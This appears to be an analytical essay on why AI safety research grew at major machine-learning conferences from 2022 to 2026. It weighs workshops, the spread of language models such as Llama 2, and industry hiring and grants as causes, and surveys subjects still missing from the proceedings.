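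Two earlier NeurIPS workshops, the one on ML safety in 2022 and SoLaR in 2023, could have contributed more. Together they accepted a little over 160 papers, while the main tracks accepted 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023. Even if every workshop paper had been part of that increase, the workshops would not account for about 100 of the additional papers. Their actual contribution must have been much smaller, because many SoLaR papers were about ethics and some authors had submitted to a main track first.

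This is the strongest evidence that something other than workshops started the rise. The timing of interpretability's growth also supports this, since it became the largest safety subject in the proceedings in 2023, a year before ICML hosted a workshop on it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), Neel Nanda likewise describes the workshop as a lagging indicator.

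Workshops could have contributed more to the growth since then, because researchers who attended in 2024 had time to submit to every conference in 2025 and 2026. Safety's share kept rising in those years, but slightly more slowly than in 2024, so the added workshops did not visibly speed up growth. They may have kept it from slowing more, but that can't be determined from yearly totals.

### Better models, jobs and grants

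The spread of language models is a better explanation. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. Papers on generative AI rose from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025, or from 15 percent of all papers to about half. Safety papers, broadly defined to include work on fairness and factual accuracy, rose from about 600 to more than 2,000, but their share grew only from 9 to 12 percent.

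These figures suggest a much smaller rise in safety research than the ninefold increase in share since 2022 that the classification study found. Both can be right, because the classification study left out most work on fairness and factual errors, so a shift from those subjects to jailbreaks or alignment training would appear as growth. Some of the apparent growth therefore probably comes from researchers who already worked on AI harms changing topics. However, keyword searches are crude, and Chalkidis and Søgaard's total includes language conferences that the classification study didn't cover.

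Better access to capable models made many of these papers possible. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months before the ICLR 2024 deadline. Academics could then download a modern chatbot, examine its internal activity and retrain it without a company's permission. Such access mattered less for some subjects, since the researchers who studied how GPT-2 fills in names used a model that OpenAI had released in 2019. But it was essential for testing how easily safety training can be undone, because those tests require a model that has had such training.

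Hiring and grants fit the evidence less well, at least as direct causes. The share of safety papers with ties to AI companies, safety organizations or their funders fell, and by 2026 most safety papers had no visible tie to any of them. If hiring by AI companies had produced the growth, that share should have held steady or risen. The number of papers with such ties did grow, so money from these sources paid for some of the increase.

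Indirect effects are harder to rule out. A doctoral student may choose alignment hoping for a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but the resulting paper would show no tie to either. Earlier grants may also have paid for the methods and software that outsiders now use.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites the same history as evidence that field-building works. It says AI safety barely existed as a field before 2017 and now appears regularly at conferences like NeurIPS. The change is real, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of field-building from the effects of everything else that happened in those years, including the release of ChatGPT.

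The fall in the share of papers with ties doesn't show whether the workshops had an effect. Successful workshops would bring in more outsiders, since a public workshop is one of the few field-building programs that reaches people outside the established network, but the release of ChatGPT would also bring in more outsiders. Checking how many of the unaffiliated authors had presented at a safety workshop before their first main-track safety paper could separate the two explanations. Most of the data already exist, because workshops that use OpenReview publish their accepted papers with authors' names.

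### Do workshops keep a subject at the margin?

Some researchers might worry that workshops harm a subject by giving it a separate, less prestigious place. A main-track reviewer who finds a safety paper unfamiliar can suggest a workshop instead of assessing the paper's ideas. Program chairs can feel that a workshop is enough for the subject. Authors may settle for a poster and not continue the work, as Perez and Ribeiro seem to have done with a paper that had an obvious follow-up.

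Non-archival rules weaken this objection, because authors give up nothing by going to a workshop first. The prize papers of 2024 show that good researchers use both routes at once. Safety research's share of the main tracks also roughly doubled by 2026, after the number of workshops jumped in 2024. If workshops had kept safety research out of the main tracks, that share should have stalled. The worry about reviewers is still worth checking. ICLR's reviews are public, so someone could check whether reviewers suggest a workshop more often for safety papers than for other papers with the same scores.

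Research on debate is a good example of a workshop supporting early work. Main tracks rarely accept a null result from one small experiment, but the 2022 workshop accepted a study of that kind, which found no benefit from debate. Two years later, a study that did find a benefit won an ICML award. Samuel Bowman was an author of both, and both used questions from the same collection. People wrote the arguments in the first study, while in the second language models wrote them and judges could see which quotations really came from the text. The early result gave later researchers a reason to look for what the first experiment had lacked.

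Bowman's group would probably have continued without the workshop, but other people might not have heard about the null result, or might have heard only about the later success. Workshops could plausibly help in this way in any subject where experiments often fail, even if the workshop paper itself doesn't reach a main track.

### Subjects that are still missing

There is little sign so far that workshops can bring a subject into the main tracks without industry interest. Among the subjects that industry neglects, control, model organisms, biological risk and AI welfare are still nearly absent from the proceedings, and policy and governance has done only a little better. However, the first workshop on technical AI governance met only in July 2025, so its papers have had little time to lead to work in the main tracks.

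Papers on some harms that the public worries about are even rarer. Chalkidis and Søgaard found none on deskilling, or people losing abilities because they rely on AI, and only two on addiction to chatbots. They found much the same priorities in companies' technical reports on leading models. Fairness, harmful content, misuse and factual accuracy got plenty of attention, while effects on users' minds got very little. They suggest that academics have followed industry, which has the money, the computing power and many of the best researchers.

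That is a reasonable interpretation, though they say their list of causes relies heavily on their own perception. The difficulty of the research could also explain much of the pattern. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a model will write a racist joke, but finding out whether it makes people worse at writing requires following them for months and comparing them with people who don't use it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar emphasis at FAccT, where critics of the AI industry have long been welcome, which suggests that corporate influence isn't the only cause.

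A workshop might matter more for these neglected subjects than it did for jailbreaks or interpretability. Companies have little commercial reason to study how to make people use chatbots less, and a new model release won't make a months-long study of users easier. If a conference hosted a series of workshops on deskilling and main-track papers followed within two or three years, it would be much harder to attribute those papers to ChatGPT or the job market.
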